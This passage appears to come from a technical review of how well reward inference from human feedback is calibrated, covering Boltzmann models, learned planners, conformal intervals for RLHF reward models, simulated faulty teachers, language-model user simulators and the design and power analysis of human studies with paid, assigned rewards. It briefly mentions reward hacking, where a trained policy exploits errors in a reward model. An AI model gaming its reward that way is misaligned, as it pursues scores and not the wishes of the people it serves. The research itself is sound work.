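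The method relies on a person being as reliable when pursuing her own reward as when pursuing an assigned one. Ghosal and colleagues admit that it may be hard to "incept" a reward into someone's head. The calibration tasks must also provoke the same biases as the real task. If the impatient person's calibration tasks involve only immediate prizes, the fitted β will be 2 and the observer's interval will be wrong. If they include a distant prize of known value 2, she will take it half the time and the fitted β will be 0. The observer will then ignore her choices, which is at least safe.

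Even a model that fits behaviour closely can lead to inaccurate reward estimates. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, a Boltzmann model with a fitted β described their behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β hardly changed from one reward to another. The inferred rewards were still worse than those inferred with the true model of the bias, because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. An exact posterior should stay wide then, so its calibration need not suffer. But Ghosal and colleagues scored the policy that was best for the posterior's average reward, and that policy does not depend on how wide the posterior is.

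### Learning the bias itself

A single number can't represent most biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the person will do. They trained it on tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in other tasks. This requires people to plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which the researchers call a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks.

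The researchers used no real people, only 12 simulated demonstrators in gridworlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network saw behaviour in 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards and had to infer the rewards in another 1,000. When it acted on the rewards it inferred, it earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. The same network earned 79.7% when trained on the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0% when trained on the assumption that they plan perfectly.

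However, the network was an imperfect planner, and for some demonstrators its errors did more harm than the biases. An exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour outperformed the learned planner for all six demonstrators without noise, even though five of them were biased. With noise added, the learned planner did better in five of the six cases. Shah and colleagues conclude that agents will need both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases until such networks improve.

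They also tried a version that replaces the known rewards with an assumption that people are close to optimal. The network therefore first learns to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. This worked nearly as well, averaging 86.4%. The results for a perfectly rational demonstrator show the effect of removing the assumption by skipping the first step. The last column gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly after the researchers moved the walls.

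| Method | Share of maximum reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the true reward, while the one that predicted worst recovered nearly all of it. The prediction scores are partly misleading, because several actions are often equally good and a method can pick a different one from the demonstrator. Even so, the last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a flexible planner can explain behaviour very well with the wrong reward. All these methods return a single best reward without a confidence estimate, so the study can't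 test calibration.

### Recalibrating on held-out answers

A researcher can also correct the model's confidence afterwards without changing the model of people itself. The simplest way is to divide all reward differences by one number, chosen so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on answers kept out of training. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is the same as changing β. It can correct general overconfidence about people's answers, but it can't reorder the rewards, so a model that has learned to reward length will still score long responses higher.

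Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee. It uses held-out examples to widen or narrow a method's intervals until they contain new observations at a chosen rate, however bad the underlying model is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model rewards in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model divides an answer's possible scores into slices of equal predicted probability. For each held-out answer, they check the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring slices, and so on, and record the number of slices in the first block that contains the answer's actual score. With 99 held-out answers and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest count for every new answer.

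If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. That count is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the interval contains the score. The formal condition for this guarantee is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint probability.

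The guarantee covers the score in the data set, such as a helpfulness rating. If a rating reflects bias or haste, the interval still covers that rating. In UltraFeedback, one of the three data sets, the scores are AI feedback, so the guarantee there doesn't apply to people. Extending the guarantee to a person's reward would require held-out people whose rewards are known.

The coverage rate is also only an average. If one answer in ten is strange, intervals could contain the score for every ordinary answer, miss it for every strange one, and still have 90% coverage. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target rate for nearly every kind of answer, but only if the reward model learns the true distribution of scores as the data grow and that distribution has a single peak.

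The main condition fails in new situations. A language model trained on the reward will drift towards answers that score highly, and these are no longer a random sample from the source of the held-out answers. If half of its answers are now strange, coverage in the example falls from 90% to 50%, just when training relies most on the intervals. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such severe shifts may make the method less reliable, and they leave continual recalibration to future work.

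They don't report how often the intervals contained the score. Instead, they measure prediction error on the half of the test answers about which each method was most confident. The new method had the lowest error on all three data sets. On HelpSteer, for example, its average error was 0.423, against 0.458 for the best alternative. This shows that narrow intervals tend to go with accurate predictions, but, like the rankings of Atari games, it doesn't show that the intervals have the right width. In the abstract, they also promise less reward hacking (policies that exploit errors in the reward), but they report results only for the reward model.

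Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, calibrate something different: what each person means by "confident". After every comparison, the user says whether she is very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. The probability that she prefers option A to option B is

P(A) = F((R(A) − R(B)) / u),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution and u grows with her stated uncertainty. To set the four values of u for each user, the researchers show her pairs of options with given reward values and ask her to answer as if those values were her own.

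One weakness is that an answer with a large u provides almost no evidence. If someone says "very uncertain", the formula puts the probability near 50% whatever the difference in reward, although her hesitation is good evidence that the difference is small. Peng and colleagues rely on the prior to pull the two rewards together, and adjust the width of the posterior in a separate step. They report better prediction accuracy and user ratings than earlier methods, in tests that included real users. But their procedure has no coverage guarantee, and it assumes that people mean the same thing by "confident" when they describe their own wishes as when they judge numbers on a screen.

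### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how people answer instead of changing the preference model. In three studies with human participants, they showed people the quantities that the model assumes they consider, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question. The target model was either partial return or the regret model of preference described earlier. All three approaches brought answers significantly closer to the target model.

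Showing people the quantities is possible only when the experimenter already knows the reward, so it mainly demonstrates that people can answer this way. Training and rewording could work in practice, provided that people keep applying the lesson to their own wishes afterward and that the training does not change those wishes. A person who has learned to judge a driving clip by its total score may start to care less about how the ride feels, and her answers would then fit the model very well. Because a close fit to the model can't rule this out, a calibration study would still have to compare the inferred reward with a known one.

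### Simulated teachers with faults

Better simulated people would not repair a method, but they could expose its weaknesses before anyone relies on it. The best-known set is in *B-Pref*, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Their simulated teachers compare two clips by a weighted total of the rewards in each:

G = Σ γ^(H − t) r(t).

H is the length of the clip and t is the time step. The teacher then chooses using the Bradley-Terry formula, with βG as each clip's score. The oracle has an infinite β, and its γ is 1, so all steps count equally. Each faulty teacher differs from the oracle in one way.

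| Teacher | Change |
|---|---|
| Noisy | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so a reward 20 steps before the end counts for 12% of its value |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the undecided teacher, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy ones. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, skipped questions and ties worked better than the oracle's perfect answers. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that forcing a teacher to choose between equally bad clips teaches the robot trivial differences.

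The researchers chose these faults and their sizes without fitting them to people, and some have odd consequences. A β of 1 makes a teacher almost perfect in a task with large rewards and almost random in one with small rewards. The mistaken teacher is right 90% of the time, whether the two clips are nearly identical or very different. An observer who fits the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 to one pair at a time will therefore infer a reward difference of about 2.2 for every pair.

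People probably make more mistakes on some clips than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate this by letting the chance of a reversed answer, N, depend on the pair:

P(A) = P*(A) × (1 − N) + P*(B) × N,

where P* is the oracle's probability. In one version N is high when the clips look alike, and in another when they differ in how hard the robot drives its joints. A third version reverses the answers for pairs that the reward model itself currently finds close. Li and colleagues also combined the last kind with each of the other two.

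They tested these teachers mainly on RIME, a method that detects wrong answers by how strongly they conflict with the reward model's predictions. Its designers had tested it with errors spread evenly over all pairs. In a simulated running task with 40% of answers reversed, RIME's return was 309 when the errors were spread evenly and about 2 when they fell on pairs that the model scored as close. When the clips in those pairs also looked alike, the return was almost zero. At an error rate of 10%, concentrated errors did more harm than evenly spread ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

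Concentrated errors weren't always worse. In the walking task with 30% of answers reversed, RIME earned 625 when the errors depended on joint force and 363 when they were spread evenly. Its filter could also make results worse overall. In the running task, at least one algorithm with no protection against errors did better than RIME in 94% of the settings.

Li and colleagues tested only simulated teachers and leave user studies to future work. Some of these teachers are also less realistic than they sound. A person who can't tell two clips apart will be right about half the time, but the simulated teacher can be wrong every time when the clips are very similar. A Boltzmann-rational chooser never does worse than chance, so these errors are closer to a systematic bias than to confusion.

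Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, picked the wrong image in 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task. The policy trained on its answers still scored −201, where 0 is best, while a policy trained with the same rate of evenly spread errors scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where they did little harm. An observer who set one β from the overall error rate would give these answers almost no weight and be badly underconfident about pairs whose images the model could easily tell apart.

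### Language models in place of people

Language models can converse and express opinions, so they might seem better stand-ins for people than a formula with an error rate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people. The study is about evaluating AI agents. It doesn't infer rewards or include a reward posterior, so its results bear on reward calibration only indirectly.

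The people and the language models played customers dealing with the same AI agent on 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The measures covered the customers' style, how they gave information, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with them, and how they rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

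The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier and the agent more successful than it was with people. They also rated the agent more favourably than people did. Some simulated customers came close to real ones on individual measures. When GPT-4o played the customer, the average gap in success rates between simulated and real customers, over tasks grouped by difficulty, was 0.096, against 0.081 between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues call this gap an expected calibration error, but it compares how often an agent succeeds with two kinds of customer, so it is neither reward calibration nor predictive calibration.

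More capable models were not reliably more like people, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did no better, and the best of them scored 67.2. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. But a language model asked to compare robot clips could well be too agreeable or too consistent in the same way, so a method tested on its answers would look better calibrated than it would be with people.

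Even a simulator that copied people's choices perfectly would not solve the original problem. To test coverage, the experimenter must give the simulated person a true reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to that step too. Two simulators, one built on each explanation of the impatient person's choices, would match her behaviour equally well. But after 100 choices, the observer who assumes β = 2 would have about 95% coverage with the simulator that has no bias and almost none with the one that halves the distant prize.

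## What would a human study need to establish calibration?

Nobody can look up a person's reward function, so a human study needs a substitute for it. The experimenter can assign participants a reward function and pay them to pursue it, watch what they choose later in new situations, or ask for their considered judgment of the finished policy. The substitute determines which statements of confidence the study can test, so this choice comes before statistical questions. Hoffman and Zhao similarly recommend, in their primer on human-robot experiments, that researchers identify what they want to measure before choosing variables.

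### Paying people to want something

Economists had a similar problem because they couldn't observe buyers' and sellers' private valuations. Vernon Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) set out a solution called induced value. In the laboratory market described in his *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), a buyer gets a table of what the experimenter will pay her for the units she acquires. If the table lists $3 for the first unit and she buys it for $2, she keeps $1. The units are worthless outside the laboratory, but the experimenter knows what they are worth to her because he set the values.

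Researchers can use this method for reward inference. A participant might earn 10 cents whenever a simulated van crosses a blue tile and lose 5 cents whenever it crosses a red one. The researcher then infers an interval for each tile's value from her answers alone and checks whether the intervals contain 10 and −5.

Smith's argument assumes that if a choice takes no effort, a person will take whichever option pays more. From this we can infer which outcomes a participant prefers but not how strongly, and a Boltzmann model depends on the strength of the preferences. If a participant's second dollar matters less to her than her first, the values that drive her choices differ slightly from the assigned ones, but keeping payments small limits this error.

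Knox and colleagues told participants to maximise a delivery van's earnings in dollars but paid everyone a flat $5. The reward was therefore assigned but not induced, and participants were playing a role. Smith accepts that role-playing can be informative, but expects the results to depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task than they would with induced rewards.

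Payment does not guarantee that people understand what they are doing. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott studied people who had a card they could exchange for $2. In this kind of experiment, participants name the lowest price at which they would sell the card, and the experimenter then draws a random price. If the drawn price is higher, the participant sells at that price; otherwise she exchanges the card for $2. Naming $2 is always best. For example, someone who asks for $3 when the drawn price is $2.50 gets $2 instead of $2.50. Yet the prices people named did not reveal the card's value, which Cason and Plott attribute to a mistake by some participants.

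Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the card task as part of a project with over 3,800 participants. People strayed equally far from the true value whether the payments were certain, a matter of chance or imaginary. They strayed less when the card was worth more, and more when the random prices covered a wider range. The researchers suggest that higher incentives may do little because the task takes little thought. Payment could therefore still matter for someone judging hundreds of routes.

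An analyst who inferred the card's value from these prices could be confidently wrong, even though every participant had been told the value. A calibration study would count such mistakes as failures of the method, so it has to check separately that participants understood the values and the rules.

Paying participants also doesn't remove the burden of thinking and acting. The experimenter sets the gross value of an outcome but can't observe this burden, so he doesn't know the outcome's net value to the participant. Smith calls this a "principle of indeterminacy." Smith recommends making rewards large relative to the work, and says that auction experiments usually pay a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two of his market experiments) to offset the trouble. But a fixed commission can't exactly offset every participant's burden, so a calibration study also has to measure effort.

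Of the three substitutes, only an assigned reward supplies a number to compare with an interval. It also lets the researcher calculate the true regret of any policy. But it can't show whether a method would be calibrated for people's own wishes, which may be vague, conflicting or still changing.

### Later choices and considered judgments

A study can test its predictions against later choices, and a well-chosen new situation can make that test much stronger. The analyst who assumed β = 5 for a person whose β was 1 estimated the distant prize's value as 1.22 when it was 2.1, yet he correctly predicted how often she would choose it over a prize worth 1. If the alternative is worth 1.8, he expects her to choose the distant prize 5% of the time, but she chooses it 57% of the time. His errors in β and the prize's value no longer cancel, so the new choice shows that his estimate of the value is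 wrong.

Testing an observer's predictions in a new situation does not reveal a bias that still affects the person's choices there. Suppose a distant prize is worth 2 to an impatient person, but the observer believes it is worth 1. The observer will still correctly predict her choices between that prize and any nearby one. To expose the error, the researcher has to remove the delay. If she can have either this prize or one worth 1 immediately, the observer expects her to choose each half the time, but she takes the better prize 88% of the time. The researcher can design this test only if he already suspects that delay is the problem.

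The main advantage of testing against later choices is that the test works when people pursue their own wishes. Participants should make these choices for themselves, with real consequences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies in which people often adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

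A considered judgment of the finished policy is closest to what a user cares about. It can also reveal a preference that the researcher left out of the reward. But nobody can convert a rating of 4 out of 5 into an amount of regret. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the lack of a standard scale may explain why their participants' ratings did not differ significantly between stopping rules.

Comparing two policies would give a better test. The posterior gives a probability that one policy is better than the other under the person's reward. If participants study both policies in the situations where the two differ most, the researcher can count how often they prefer the policy that the posterior gave an 80% chance of being better. This tests a statement about the reward but can't test an interval, and a participant's judgment may have the same bias as her earlier answers.

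### A design with known rewards

The main part of a calibration study should therefore use assigned rewards, with a smaller follow-up on people's own wishes. Suppose participants compare routes in a game where each move of a van costs 2 cents and each of three tile colours adds or subtracts some amount. The method is given the cost of a move, which fixes the scale, and has to infer the three tile values. Plain colours are safer than coins or sheep, which participants already have ideas about.

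Before each task, the researcher draws the three values from the method's prior, because the coverage guarantee holds only on average over that prior. If the prior allows values too extreme to pay out, the researcher should truncate it and give the method the same truncated prior. Participants also need a starting balance, so they can lose money when they choose badly.

Each participant does eight tasks, each with a different set of assigned values. Ghosal and colleagues had people work with five assigned rewards each, so eight is demanding but probably feasible. The values stay on the screen throughout each task, because a participant who forgets an assigned value makes an error she wouldn't make about her own wishes.

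Each task begins with instructions, practice and a short comprehension test, which should be separate from the answers the method learns from. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people and removed 58 for low scores on a comprehension survey. They then removed another 35 for preferring to hit a sheep, which left 50. The second rule is a problem for a calibration study because it removes people whose answers contradict the assigned reward, and such answers cause intervals to miss that reward.

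Suppose a method's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time for the 50 people kept in the analysis, but only 50% of the time for the 93 who were excluded. The study would report 95% coverage, although coverage across all 143 people would be 66%. Knox and colleagues also chose the pass mark for their survey after looking at the distribution of scores. A calibration study should fix its exclusion rules in advance and report coverage with and without the excluded people.

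In each task, the participant compares 40 pairs of routes. The method learns from 24 answers, and another 8 test its predictions. The remaining 8 questions repeat earlier ones with the left and right routes swapped. Repeats are more informative here than in most studies because the researcher knows the reward, and so can detect repeated errors as well as inconsistent answers. A participant who chooses the same wrong route twice probably has a bias or has misunderstood something.

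The researcher varies the effort of answering by showing the number of tiles of each colour for half of the questions and having the participant count them herself for the other half. Some of the repeated questions switch between the two displays. The routes and their values don't change, so any consistent difference in her answers comes from counting. In a study of demonstrations, the researcher could vary the number of key presses instead.

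At five seconds per question, the 320 questions would take about 27 minutes, plus time to learn eight sets of values. Two sessions would probably be better than one. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants learned a rule for judging routes in one game and then had to apply it in a second game with different rewards. Those who learned to judge by regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the simpler partial-return rule, and their training had no measurable effect on their answers in the second game.

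Every participant also needs a matched simulated demonstrator. It has the same assigned values and answers the same questions in the same order, but it chooses by the Boltzmann formula with the β that the method assumes. The researcher can run it 1,000 times per task, so chance has almost no effect on its average coverage. If participants happen to be assigned values for which even an exact method has poor coverage, coverage will also be poor for their simulated demonstrators.

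Finally, the researcher tests the learned rewards on new maps, which he generates before collecting any data. On the original maps, the robot's regret may be zero simply because two different rewards lead to the same route. On each new map, the robot plans the best route under its posterior, and the researcher calculates that route's regret under the assigned values. Participants do no extra work, so he can use hundreds of maps. But they all test the same posterior, so extra maps don't increase the number of independent cases.

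### Which results should the researchers register?

Researchers can analyse data like these in many ways, so they should register their main outcomes before they begin, as Drichoutis and colleagues did. The first outcome is a coverage curve, which shows how often the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals contained the assigned value. The three tile values in a task are not independent, because a person who misreads one route can distort all of them. The main analysis should therefore use one value per task, chosen in advance, such as the value of the blue tiles.

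The second result is how often the true regret on the new maps exceeded the stated bound. A 95% bound should fail in no more than 5% of tasks. The average size of the failures matters too, since a one-cent miss is much less serious than a one-dollar miss.

The third result is the width of the intervals. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a method could report the whole range of possible values in 95% of tasks and an impossible value in the other 5%. Its 95% intervals would then have perfect coverage and be useless. One way to combine width and coverage is the interval score, which for a 95% interval is

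score = width + 40 × (distance by which the interval misses).

Lower scores are better. An interval 10 cents wide that misses by 1 cent scores 50, while one 30 cents wide that contains the true value scores 30. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of a miss. With this factor, a method's average score under its own predictive distribution is best when it reports that distribution's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, so widening or narrowing the interval doesn't help.

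Interval widths are easiest to interpret next to those from the matched simulator. If the intervals for people are just as narrow but miss more often, the method is overconfident about people. If they are wider and have the same coverage, people's answers contained less information and the method correctly allowed for it.

The fourth result is predictive calibration, measured on the 8 answers per task that the method didn't learn from. It can differ from the reward results. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ten people trained to judge by partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return model significantly better than a control group's. But the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often. The paper's explanation is that partial-return answers can leave the reward undetermined. The experiment measured policy performance,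 not calibration.

### Where does a gap come from?

If coverage is 95% for the simulators and 60% for people, one way to find out why is to give the simulator one human feature at a time, at the strength measured in the participants. These features could include their rate of careless answers, their response to effort, or the tendency of their errors to come in runs. The table shows how this would work in the two-prize case, after 100 choices between a nearby prize worth 1 and a distant prize worth 2. The observer assumes β = 2 and independent choices.

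| Simulated chooser | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Follows the observer's model | 95% |
| Discounts the distant prize by 10% | 68% |
| Chooses in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 | 81% |
| Does both | 61% |

The discounting alone lowers coverage by 27 percentage points, and the grouping alone lowers it by 14. Together they lower it by only 34, because their effects overlap. A researcher who added the discounting first would attribute only 7 points to the grouping. Testing each feature twice is safer, once by adding it to the plain simulator and once by removing it from the most human-like one.

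A second approach changes the likelihood instead of the demonstrator. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before the demonstrations, to estimate how reliable each person is and adjust β. With eight tasks per person, the researchers could fit a likelihood to each person's answers on four tasks, using the known rewards. They would then infer the rewards in the other four as if they were unknown, and repeat the process with the halves swapped. The fitting and test tasks must be separate, because using a task's true reward to fit the likelihood would make coverage on that task look too good.

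The fitted likelihood also gives the researchers a simulator for each person. Suppose the standard method has 95% coverage with the standard simulator, 75% with the fitted simulators and 60% with the real people. The fitted simulators account for 20 points of the 35-point drop, and the other 15 come from something the fitted model leaves out. If coverage on the real people rises to 80% when the method uses their fitted likelihoods, fitting partly fixes the problem.

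Some of the unexplained 15 points might come from people who never really adopted the assigned reward. To check this, researchers could pay a random half of the participants by results and the rest a flat fee. If coverage is much better for those paid by results, part of the gap reflects motivation in the experiment rather than a fault that would appear when people pursue their own goals.

### How many people?

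Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, urge researchers in human-robot interaction to do a power analysis when they design a study. This means calculating how likely the study is to detect an effect of a given size. The calculation is fairly simple for coverage.

A human study would need more than the 11 people in the study by Trinh and colleagues. Suppose each person supplies one interval and all 11 intervals contain the true value. The true coverage could still be as low as about 76% (a one-sided 95% bound), because the chance of this result at 76% coverage is 0.76¹¹, or about 5%.

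To distinguish 95% coverage from 85% with 80% power, the researchers need about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 53

independent cases. In practice, they could decide that coverage is too low if at least 6 of the 53 intervals miss. This would happen about 5% of the time if coverage were really 95%, and about 83% of the time if it were 85%.

Estimating coverage precisely takes more data. If the true figure is 95%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points requires about

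n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 203

independent cases.

Eight tasks by the same person are not eight independent cases, so the earlier correction for grouped choices applies here too. If each person does m tasks and ρ is the correlation between her results, the number of people needed is

n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

Here ρ measures how well one hit or miss predicts another for the same person, and it can differ from the correlation between that person's answers. The table assumes eight tasks per person.

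| Correlation between a person's results | People needed to distinguish 95% from 85% | People needed to estimate 95% to within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 115 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only a working assumption, and a pilot study could roughly estimate the real figure. The numbers in the middle column are optimistic because the formulas are less reliable with so few people. With a correlation of 0.2, giving each person 16 tasks would reduce the number of people needed from 61 to 51, and no number of tasks could reduce it below 41.

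These numbers count only the people whose data the researchers keep. If they lost participants at the same rate as Knox and colleagues, they would need to recruit about 175 people to keep 61. Later experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* kept conditions comparable by having each excluded participant's replacement judge the same pairs. Replacing people doesn't make the remaining participants any more typical, so the excluded people's results still belong in the report.

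A sample of 61 people would give a good estimate of average coverage but a poor one of any one person's coverage. Even if all eight of someone's intervals contain the true value, that person's coverage could be as low as about 69%. The average can also hide poor coverage for a minority. If coverage is 97% for most people but 50% for the remaining 15%, the overall figure is 90%, which looks like a mild problem.

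### Recruitment, expertise and adaptive questions

Coverage depends on who answers the questions, so a result applies only to people like the participants. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) examines whom researchers recruited for 827 studies published at the leading conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Trinh and colleagues recruited on a university campus. Knox and colleagues used online workers in the United States with at least 100 completed jobs and an approval rating of at least 99%. Such workers are probably more careful than the average buyer of a household robot, so a method calibrated for them could be overconfident about other people.

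The study would also need to compare experts with novices, because they may differ in their biases as well as in how often they slip. A delivery driver, for example, might ignore the assigned values and choose the route she would take at work. Under the assumptions above, detecting coverage of 85% separately for experts and novices would take at least 16 people in each group. Estimating each group's coverage to within 3 points would take 61 people per group.

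Adaptive questions complicate the comparison with simulators. Many methods choose each question based on earlier answers, so a person and her simulated counterpart will soon see different questions. Like stopping early, choosing questions this way does no harm if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, an early mistake can lead the method to ask questions that reinforce that mistake.

The main experiment should therefore use fixed questions, and a second group should answer adaptive ones. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the adaptation, the researchers could give each adaptive sequence to another person with the same assigned values, whose answers would not change the questions. If coverage is lower for the people whose answers shaped the sequences, the adaptation itself lowers it. Good coverage with fixed questions alone would not justify using the method to decide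 when to stop asking.

Lindner and El-Assady point out that some systems have no separate learning phase and keep learning from people during use. A single session can't show whether such a system's confidence stays calibrated as its users change. The researchers could invite participants back after a few weeks, assign them new values, and check whether likelihoods fitted in the first session still give good coverage.

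### From games to people's own goals

Smith responds to the charge that laboratory experiments are unrealistic by arguing that what holds in the laboratory also holds elsewhere if the relevant conditions are similar, a principle he calls parallelism. Whether they are similar is an empirical question, and he puts part of the burden on critics to show that behaviour outside the laboratory differs. This is reasonable for a general law of markets, but coverage depends on the prior, the questions and the people, and small changes in any of them can change it a lot. A company that wants to rely on a household robot's stated confidence would need evidence from tasks much closer to housework.

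A failure in the game would be more informative than a success. If the intervals miss the true reward too often even when people know their reward exactly, can see it on the screen and earn money by following it, there is little reason to trust the same method with wishes people can't put into words. The exception is a failure caused by the assignment, such as confusion about the rules. The comprehension tests and the comparison of payment schemes matter because they can help identify such failures.

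A follow-up could ask the same participants about their own preferences, such as how a car should drive them. The method would infer each participant's reward from comparisons of short rides, then predict their choices between longer rides on new roads. Participants would also study pairs of finished driving policies and say which they would rather live with. If the stated probabilities matched these choices and judgments about as well as they did in the game, that would be some evidence that the game results carry over. It would not rule out a bias that affects all of a participant's answers in the same way. For example, if someone always picks the faster ride because a short clip never makes them carsick, the method could pass both tests and the car would still drive too fast for them.
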